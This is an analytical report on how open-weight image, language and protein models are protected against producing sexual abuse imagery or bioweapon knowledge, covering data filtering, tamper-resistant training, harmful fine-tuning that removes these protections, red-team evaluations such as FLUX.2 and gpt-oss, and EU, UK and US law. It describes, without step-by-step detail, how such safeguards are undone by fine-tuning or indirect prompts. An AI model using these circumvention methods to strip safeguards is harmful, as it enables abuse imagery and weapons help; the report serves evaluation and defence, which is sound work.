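Most of the measurements again come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. ResAlign has the broadest coverage, with further tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models. Nudity stayed below 9% after harmless fine-tuning in every case. None of the papers on IMMA, GIFT, meta-unlearning and ResAlign reports protecting a FLUX model or a video generator such as Wan, or testing whether an immunized model can still undress someone in a photograph. Word-based erasure looked much better on Stable Diffusion than on FLUX, and there is little reason to expect immunization to transfer better.

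Stable Diffusion 2.0 never learned much about nudity because its developers strictly filtered its training data, but it did not appear easier to protect than the unfiltered version 1.4. With ResAlign, its rate after training on the users' pictures was 7.8%, compared with 6.9% for version 1.4. The two tests used different kinds of fine-tuning, and neither involved explicit pictures, so filtering may still help against deliberate relearning.

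According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, even resistance to accidental relearning during harmless fine-tuning is largely under-evaluated. Blocking child sexual abuse material is harder still, because methods that train a model to resist modification, like erasure from picture pairs, use examples of the content they block.

Nobody has shown how long a persistent person would need to undo immunization. The longest harmful fine-tune in these papers is GIFT's 2,500 steps, which would take about 42 minutes at an assumed one second per step. A model that passes such a test might still fail after an afternoon of fine-tuning. In Creţu and colleagues' formula for the cost of misuse, immunization is an attempt to increase $t_1$, the time needed to modify the model. The experiments show that it can do so under some conditions, but they don't establish a minimum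 for $t_1$. A company that cites them as grounds for releasing a model therefore has no basis for promising a delay of days, let alone years.

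## The same methods applied to biological and chemical weapons knowledge

Developers use much the same methods to try to keep open-weight models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons as they do for sexual imagery. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Researchers can test these models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless subjects, which is legally much simpler than testing for abuse imagery. They have also run harmful fine-tuning for far longer than the 2,500 steps that GIFT's developers tried on an image model.

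### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models differed mainly in how much text related to biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had collected from papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of the documents in the main dataset contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into training. A small classifier then sorted the rest into those to keep and those to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more terms, or 8.4% of the main dataset. On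 a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword search found 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute used in training because a fast text search handled most documents. Developers of image models have no equally good shortcut. The best caption-based methods that Creţu and colleagues tested found only 59% to 68% of the pictures of children.

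O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, a public test of expert knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second, harder version, the model rates each of the four options separately. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The last column of the table gives the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

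| Filter | Options shown | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were shown. The unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original test. A stronger model would have more knowledge to lose, and might infer more from the text left after filtering.

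### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text, much as GIFT does for pictures.

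The 305 million tokens are only 0.06% of each model's original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tune of this length costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable text, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it a person would need.

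Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. Photo editing has a similar weakness, but the model's help matters much more there because an undressing tool has to draw a body that the photograph doesn't show.

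The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on papers containing false biology. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false papers how people write about the subject.

### Tamper-resistant training and its reassessment

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR, which begins with a model whose hazardous knowledge the developer has already suppressed. Like ResAlign, it then simulates varied fine-tunes and adjusts the released weights $\theta$ to make them fail. In simplified form, it minimises

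$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a(\theta)$ are the weights after a simulated fine-tune $a$. The first term is low if the model still does badly on the hazardous subject after the fine-tune, and the second is low if the model still handles ordinary text as it did before. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ mattered. When the researchers raised the model's error on hazardous text, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of a simulated fine-tune and then fell back. Maximising entropy instead, which means training the model to spread its predictions over many possible next words, made the simulated fine-tunes fail from beginning to end.

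The table shows WMDP scores before and after harmful fine-tuning, averaged over up to 26 fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. RMU is an earlier method that suppresses knowledge without preparing the model to resist fine-tuning.

| Subject | No protection | RMU | TAR | General knowledge, unprotected and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
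| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points in each case. Few companies would accept that loss in a product. Image models immunized with IMMA had a similar problem.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran three of the biology tests on a later version of the TAR model, using the original code but repeating each fine-tune five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the resulting range. In all three tests, however, the highest-scoring of the five runs brought the model above 60%, close to its score before any protection. Small changes to the fine-tuning also made it undo the protection more reliably.

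Averages hide this kind of failure. If a fine-tune works one time in five, the average result looks reassuring, but someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.8^5$). The TAR paper's later version averaged results across 28 fine-tunes, but 20 of them were variants of a single approach, so the number of tests was also a poor guide to how many kinds of attack the model could survive.

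The scores also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. An early version of TAR scored near chance on the biology test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The later version didn't have this problem, though it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on general biology, without the restricted material, restored much of the score, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

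The researchers who retested TAR covered only its biology version, so its chemistry scores have not had the same scrutiny. They suggest that developers describe protection the way makers of safes do, by stating which attacks it withstands and for how long. One rating for safes, for example, certifies only that an expert with common burglary tools could not get in within 15 minutes.

Other research supports both of their main points. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that suppressed biology knowledge returned after training on school mathematics or news articles, much as guns returned to an image model after training on pictures of a dog. The paper's own method improved resistance to such training by 23% on average over RMU. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* shows the role of chance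 in a comparison of two protection methods for language models, each run with three random seeds. After fine-tuning, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37, and BECON had 27, 25 and 25. Lower scores are safer, so RepNoise looks safer on the first seed and BECON on the other two.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing a model's resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can also change its behaviour without training it.

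### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the open-weight language model gpt-oss in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, reusing filters from an earlier model, and had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. Before the release, it also tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a private copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. The researchers assumed an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

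OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal safety group concluded that the worst-case copy would not reach its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The copy did worse than o3, a private OpenAI model below that level, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models much more capable in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the special fine-tuning.

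Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison also has a weakness as a rule for future releases. If every company measures its new model against the best public one, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. The fixed "High" level guards against this if the company keeps to it.

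The filter seems to have achieved little. After similar fine-tuning to stop refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a private model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biology data in this way. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models may differ in other ways. Still, halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from. Friedrich and colleagues likewise found that when the share of unsafe pictures in an image model's training data was high, nearly halving it barely reduced the model's unsafe output.

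OpenAI disclosed more than most open-weight developers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published shortly before gpt-oss, found no public sign that the leading ones rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Many do filter their training data, and Maiwald and colleagues count Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 among the filtered models. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the documents companies publish with their models often omit how much data they removed. Without that figure, nobody can tell why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but apparently not in gpt-oss.

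### Genome and protein models

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Among these, the best-known case of filtering is Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used Evo 2 as its main test case because the model performs well on many tasks and because the exclusion allowed a test of how well data filtering works. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a study by Black and others found that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes could improve some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. Because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists, that study could not show how much the exclusion had limited the model before fine-tuning.

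Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training both filtered and unfiltered versions of a protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the researchers checked how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so the filter blocked nearly two-thirds of the improvement. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost the same amount in both versions, 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

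Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid this for less than $80, even in the largest model. The computing required grew faster than model size. The 3-billion-parameter model was 20 times as large as one with 150 million parameters, but took at least 30 times as much computing to restore. If that trend continued, restoring a model would cost a million dollars only once it had trillions of parameters. This is a crude extrapolation, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind and size.

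They also suggest controlling access to the sensitive data. Their results partly support this: when they removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not make up for the loss by learning from others. However, further training on laboratory results for permitted, non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in mutation prediction between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one.

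Developers may eventually have an alternative to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues describe recent work in which training confines hazardous knowledge to a small, removable part of the network. The developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the full model only to trusted users.

### Why biology and nudity might differ

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues likewise find that the effects of filtering last longer for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies or narrow scientific topics. By this reasoning, nudity should be hard to filter out permanently, because it is visually simple, examples are common online, and a model can assemble much of it from lawful pictures.

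This explanation is an inference from separate studies, since no experiment has compared the two subjects directly. The results on harmless fine-tuning fit it best. Training on encyclopedia text did not bring back biological knowledge in the filtered language models, whereas Friedrich and colleagues found that training on safe pictures made a filtered image model clearly less safe. Even this comparison is loose, because their result was not limited to nudity and their pictures may have been closer to the filtered material than an encyclopedia is to virology.

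The protein results fit less well. Protein sequences are as technical as anything in *Deep Ignorance*, and the developers removed an entire field, yet restoring it was cheap. In fact the two cases took about the same amount of computing. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token. For the language model, that gives

$$6 \times 6.9\ \text{billion} \times 305\ \text{million} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

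operations, compared with between $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ for the largest protein model. *Deep Ignorance* presents its result as strong resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues call theirs "not durable". The first compares filtering with weaker methods, and the second asks whether an ordinary person could afford to undo it.

Access to the data does differ. Anyone can download most protein sequences from public databases, while assembling a good collection of text on biological threats takes expertise and money. This suggests that scarce data protects a filtered language model more than the difficulty of the subject does. An image model filtered to remove nudity lacks that protection, because anyone who wants to restore the ability can find pictures in minutes.

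A partial success is also more useful to someone making NCII. An answer about biology is at most one step towards a weapon, and a novice may not be able to tell whether it is right. A fake nude causes harm as soon as someone shares it, and the person making it can see whether it worked and try again if it didn't. The same score after fine-tuning could therefore mean quite different levels of danger in the two subjects. This is a judgment about how people misuse models, and none of these studies measured it.

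The difference may grow as models get larger. In the protein experiments, filtering had more effect in larger models and was harder to undo. For images, Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect less as datasets grow. Friedrich and colleagues saw little change with a larger image model, but they started from 1.2 billion parameters, which is small compared with the image generators companies now release.

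## Testing the restrictions before release

While the weights are still private, a developer who finds a weakness can retrain the model. Tests therefore need to cover both how the model responds to prompts and how easily someone could change it. Good results on prompts are weak evidence that the model will resist changes. For example, the Co-Erasing method suppressed nudity well until researchers fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog.

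### A test plan

The table lists the steps roughly from those that take the fewest resources to those that take the most, so a developer can stop and fix the model as soon as it fails one. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests for nudity | Whether the restriction works at all | Users who word the request differently |
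| Indirect requests | Whether the restriction depends on particular words | Wordings that the testers didn't think of |
| Edits of clothed photographs | Whether the model will undress a person the user supplies | Tools that combine the model with other software |
| The same tests on models already available | Whether the release would make NCII easier to produce | Whether the violation rate is acceptable in itself |
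| Retests at each checkpoint | Which stage of training weakened the restriction | Changes that users make later |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Whether ordinary users could undo the restriction by accident | Deliberate attempts |
| Fine-tuning on adult nudity | How much time and money it takes to undo the restriction on purpose | Methods that the testers didn't try |

Testers can make a request indirectly by hiding it in an innocent scene, disguising its wording, or asking for several harmless features that together describe a nude. The last method also tests whether the model can combine separate features into a nude, an ability that can survive both filtering and erasure.

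The photographs for the editing tests should show synthetic adults, or real adults who have agreed to take part. They should vary in sex, skin colour, build and clothing, because a restriction that holds for women in summer dresses may fail for men or for people in winter coats. Testers should also make harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a jacket or moving the person to a swimming pool, to check whether the restriction spoils ordinary editing and whether the model sometimes removes clothes without being asked.

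People then have to look at the pictures, because a nudity detector can't determine whether the person in them is still identifiable. Classifiers also differ in their results. Friedrich and colleagues found that LlavaGuard's results matched those of three other classifiers on only 62% to 70% of a sample of training pictures. Two people should label each picture separately, without knowing which model made it, and the developer should report how often they disagreed.

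Repeated testing can make a model look safer than it is. If the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes a particular set of prompts, a good score on those prompts is no longer good evidence of how it will respond to others. Testers can avoid this by reserving some prompts for the final model. They should also test the versions that people will run. Many users round a model's weights to fit it on a cheaper computer, and Casper and colleagues list this among the changes that can weaken a model's safety.

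### The FLUX.2 evaluation

Black Forest Labs followed much of this plan before releasing the five models in its FLUX.2 family. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to make the models produce NCII and CSAM, using about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts contained only text. Others included one or more pictures, with instructions to undress a clothed person, make someone look younger, or merge several people into one scene.

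Human labellers judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and whether anyone could still identify that person from the prompt, the supplied pictures or general knowledge. They also noted how a model had avoided a violation, such as by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. Knowing this is useful to a developer because a model that crops a nude picture may still be able to draw the rest of it.

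The company published the results in February 2026. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Training to prevent abuse had cut violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The smaller FLUX.2 models, which the company expects people to run most widely on their own computers, had the fewest violations.

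These results are encouraging, and the test was fairly realistic, particularly because it included photo editing, which most research on erasure leaves out. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the test, chose the models for comparison and published the findings itself. The company also used the results from each checkpoint to refine its training. If Cinder tested the final models on the same prompts, the reduction may overstate how well the restrictions work on new prompts.

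The comparison has other weaknesses. Some of the competing models can't edit pictures, so Cinder tested them only on text prompts, and their totals don't cover the same attacks. The test also included models from other firms but left out the modified versions that hobbyists share. Someone who wants to make NCII today can use one of those versions, so comparing a new release with them would better show whether it adds to the danger.

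Black Forest Labs says standard moderation can eliminate most, if not all, of the remaining violations. Such moderation helps only where a business runs the checks on its own servers.

The company acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects FLUX.2 to be harder to modify for abuse than other models, because doing so would take more skill, data and computing power. That is plausible for a model with filtered training data, but the company gives no measurements to support it.

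Friedrich and colleagues also tested two FLUX.2 models, dev and klein, in their comparison of released models, which found that newer models were less safe overall. They plot both on a chart but print no figures for them, so their results can't be used to check the company's precisely. They also measured something different from the company, using only text prompts and a definition of unsafe content that went well beyond sexual images. They point out that a developer may concentrate on illegal content such as NCII and CSAM, and that its model could do well by that standard but still do badly by a broader one. Newer models also follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic images, which can raise the unsafe rate even if the safeguards are no weaker. The first author works at Black Forest Labs, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison.

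### Relative reductions and actual rates

Black Forest Labs reports each model's violation rate only as a share of the rate for the worst performer, Hunyuan Image 3.0, and does not give that model's own rate.

A model can still produce prohibited content often after a large relative reduction. If it does so for 40% of test prompts, a 90% reduction leaves 4%. If it starts at 2%, the same reduction leaves 0.2%. By Creţu and colleagues' effort formula, a user would need 74 tries for a 95% chance of success at the 4% rate and 1,497 at the 0.2% rate. At five seconds a try, that is about six minutes compared with about two hours.

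A 77% reduction leaves 23% of the original violations, more than ten times the 2% left by a 98% reduction. If two models both started at a hypothetical violation rate of 40%, the first would end at 9.2% and the second at 0.8%.

Very low rates are hard to measure because testers see so few violations. Suppose a model's true violation rate is $p$ and each of $n$ prompts is an independent try. The chance of seeing no violations at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

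$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. With 3,800 prompts the limit falls to about 0.08%, but Cinder had to divide its prompts between text and editing, and between NCII and CSAM. If it divided them evenly, each of the four groups had 950 prompts, and a perfect score in one group would still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

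Ratios are even less certain. If one model produces 2 violations in 1,000 prompts and another produces 20, the developer can truthfully report ten times fewer violations, but with counts this small, the 95% range for the true ratio runs from about 2.4 to nearly 90. Black Forest Labs doesn't publish its violation counts, so outsiders can't calculate the range for its tenfold figure.

These calculations understate the uncertainty. Testers learn less from twenty variations on one idea than from twenty different ideas, and no list of prompts is a random sample of what users will try. Chance also affects each picture, because the model starts from random noise. In the first version of the paper by Friedrich and colleagues, one filtered model's unsafe rate varied from 13.5% to 19.9% when they changed only the random seeds for generating 10,000 pictures. That range is uncertain because the results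 appear to contain copying mistakes. Testers can account for this variation by generating several pictures for each prompt and reporting how much the results vary.

An automatic judge can't measure very low rates either. LlavaGuard raises false alarms about 1% of the time, so a developer using it could not tell a true rate of 0.2% from zero.

### Testing for CSAM risk without making CSAM

In most places, a developer can't lawfully test a model by asking it for CSAM. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, is already illegal in Britain. A tester who accidentally creates a criminal image may also commit an offence, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)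 reports that the minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that developers and child-safety bodies faced serious legal risks if they tested models.

Black Forest Labs says that Cinder's labellers classified some pictures as "potential CSAM", based on apparent age, nudity and other sexual or abusive features. The company does not explain how Cinder kept this part of the evaluation lawful, which other developers would need to know before copying the method.

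One lawful approach is to use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses. Another is to test separately whether the model can draw nude adults, draw clothed children in everyday scenes, and make a clothed adult look younger, without ever asking for these components together. If the model can do all three, the developer should assume it can also produce abuse images. If it can't draw nude adults even after fine-tuning on adult nudity, it is much less likely to produce nude images of children.

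The results don't give a rate for the illegal combination. Suppose a model draws a nude adult in 2% of tries and a child in 90%. Multiplying the two gives 1.8%, which is a fair estimate only if the two abilities are independent. The true rate could be higher if the developer trained the restriction only on adults and it works less well for children, or lower if the model's training data included few pictures of children.

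Component tests carry some legal risk too, because a model asked for a nude adult may draw someone who looks under 18. Testers should specify mature adults and get legal advice beforehand on handling any image that may be illegal.

The same approach lets testers check a model for NCII without making a fake nude of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. They can ask for a clothed portrait to see whether the model can reproduce a celebrity's face, and test undressing on images of synthetic adults.

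### Authorised testing in the UK

Britain has begun to create a legal route for more direct tests. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's page on the Act. Section 111, in force since 29 June, lets ministers create defences for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defences could cover making indecent images of children and fake intimate images of adults, so authorised testers might be able to test for both.

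The power in the original bill was limited to investigating tools for making child abuse images. A UK government policy paper says ministers wanted a broader power because, without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out testing. Ministers could also attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group to keep test data secure, prevent illegal images from leaking and support researchers who might find the work distressing.

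The Act permits a test only after ministers have made regulations, Parliament has approved them, and ministers have authorised the tester. It is unclear whether this had happened by late 2026, so a developer should confirm that it has an authorisation before beginning such tests. A British defence would not protect a developer from prosecution in another country.

If the scheme goes ahead, authorised testers could find out how well the harmless stand-ins work. They could run the glasses test and a direct test on the same models and publish only how closely the results agreed. Developers without an authorisation would then know how much to rely on the glasses test.

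### What video developers have reported

Few developers of open-weight video models have published anything comparable to the FLUX.2 evaluation. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular model families and noted how much information each contained about five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Model families that mention it | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10 | Less than a paragraph each |
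| Suppressing content after training, or resisting modification | 1 of 10 | At least a paragraph |
| Testing for sexual content | 1 of 10 | Less than a paragraph |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mentioning NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | At least a paragraph in 3 |

The reports for six of the ten model families described no technical safeguards. Only Cosmos's developers described safeguards added after training, and only CogVideoX's developers mentioned testing. No report mentioned testing a model after fine-tuning.

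Some developers may have done more than they reported. Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English, though some of the companies work mainly in other languages. The researchers also wrote to the developers of all ten families and got one short reply, from the CogVideoX team. The team said they had filtered some sexual data and tested the model's capabilities, but did not say how much. A developer that had run thorough tests would have had good reason to say so.

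Staged release can reveal problems that a test team misses, but none of the ten reported using it. A developer could first let people use the model on its own servers, then let them fine-tune it there, and study what they try to do before publishing the weights. This takes money and time, and the most determined abusers might wait for the full release. But the developer would see how well the restriction works with ordinary users and their fine-tunes while it can still change the restriction.

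The lack of fine-tuning tests extends beyond video models. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. They also note that researchers have no standard procedure for these tests. One team may report resistance in training steps and another in computing power or human effort, so the results are hard to compare. A developer can therefore choose the test its model is most likely to pass.

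### What an outside assessor should ask to see

A published summary is rarely enough to judge a model. An assessor should ask the developer for:

- the number of prompts, pictures and violations in each category, with text and editing separate, for the final model and every model in the comparison;
- a random sample of the pictures, including those that the labellers passed as safe, so that the assessor can label them again (any suspected CSAM must go through the proper legal channels instead);
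- evidence that the tested file is identical to the one the developer will publish, which a cryptographic hash can provide;
- the violation rate that would have delayed the release, and proof that the developer chose it before seeing the results;
- every fine-tuning run, including the worst, with the time, data and computing it took and the result of the same run on an unrestricted model;
- the testers' contract, or at least how long they had, what they were not allowed to try and whether they could publish without the developer's approval.

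The assessor should also be able to fine-tune the model independently. Casper and colleagues report that papers on tamper-resistant methods often describe models that withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. They know of no such method that lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams tested it. The gap may be smaller than it looks because one step can use many examples, and most of this evidence comes from language models. Even so, an assessor who sees only the developer's own fine-tuning results should expect the restriction to fail sooner than those results suggest.

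## Publishing the weights: law, licences and hosting sites

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. It can delete the file from its own page, but anyone with a copy can keep using it or upload it somewhere else. Runway ML took down an early version of Stable Diffusion in 2024, after people had been downloading and modifying it for nearly two years. A corrected version helps only if people switch to it, and someone who wants to make NCII has a reason to keep the old one.

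Mistakes in training data persist in models that have already been released. LAION cleaned its dataset in 2024, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that people still commonly use models trained on the original.

### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited some AI systems that make NCII or CSAM. The EU added the ban to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. For adults, it covers realistic images, videos and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers CSAM.

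A company may not put a system on the market that is intended to make such material, which rules out undressing apps. The ban also covers general-purpose systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no "significant technical modification". Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

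The recitals, which explain how lawmakers meant the articles to work, list safeguards that a company could use. Most of these safeguards depend on the company controlling the computer that runs the model.

| Safeguard in the recitals | What happens to it once others download the weights |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the missing content back in |
| Refusal training | Lasts, but further training can weaken it |
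| Prompt guardrails and output filters | Work only while the user leaves them on |
| Usage restrictions | Remain in the licence, with little means of enforcing them |
| Abuse detection | Stops, because the developer can't see what people do |
| Acting on reports of misuse | Possible for copies on hosting sites, impossible for private ones |

According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The word "demonstrably" gives developers a strong reason to test their models and keep the results. A technical report that mentions no safeguards, like those for most of the video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined, would do little to support a defence.

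How much an open-weight developer must do under the ban depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt clearly doesn't count. Switching off a filter that comes with the model probably doesn't either, so a classifier like the one in Stable Diffusion 1 would be a weak defence. Adapters are harder to classify, because training one takes some skill but loading one someone else has trained may take only a few clicks.

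If regulators treat loading an adapter as insignificant, developers will have to show that their models resist modification to a degree no published method has reliably achieved. If regulators treat it as significant, a company could comply by filtering its data, even if its model was later used to build hundreds of undressing tools. The Commission may settle this in its guidelines. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

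It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights published on their own. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most of its rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. But those prohibitions apply to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes weights with a working demo has probably released a system, while one that uploads only the weights could argue that it hasn't.

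The recitals suggest that lawmakers had open releases in mind. They require a company to correct misuse that others observe or report, as far as is reasonable given how it distributed the system, and cite open-source releases as an example. An open-weight developer could publish a stronger version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it could not be expected to delete private copies.

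The ban leaves out much harmful imagery. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts stay covered, so it wouldn't cover many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis. It also excludes changes to an existing intimate image, such as a new background, that expose nothing more and don't alter the sexual activity shown.

The ban on NCII doesn't cover sexual pictures of people who don't exist, so it still allows much of the lawful adult work that a broad data filter would make harder. Makers of a system intended for intimate images of real people must distribute it in a way that lets them reliably collect and demonstrate consent. That seems almost impossible with a file that anyone can download and run offline.

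Companies can still test for prohibited output if national law gives them a defence, since the recitals explicitly include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The ban applies to people using a system only if their purpose is to make the prohibited material. A separate 2024 directive requires EU countries to criminalise making and then publishing fake images of a person in sexually explicit activity (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*).

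### Britain and the United States

British law focuses on tools made for abuse. Sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 set out new offences concerning undressing tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences. A "purported" intimate image is a fake that appears to be a real photograph or film of a person.

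The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also proposed an offence for CSAM generators. As introduced by the government in 2025, the offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. An adapter trained on abuse images would clearly qualify. A general-purpose model that could produce such images only by combining other things it had learned probably would not, because nobody made it for that purpose. Under this wording, a careless developer of a base model would therefore face less legal risk than someone who fine-tuned it to produce abuse images.

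In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act helps victims whose images are already circulating, but it doesn't require developers to restrict their models.

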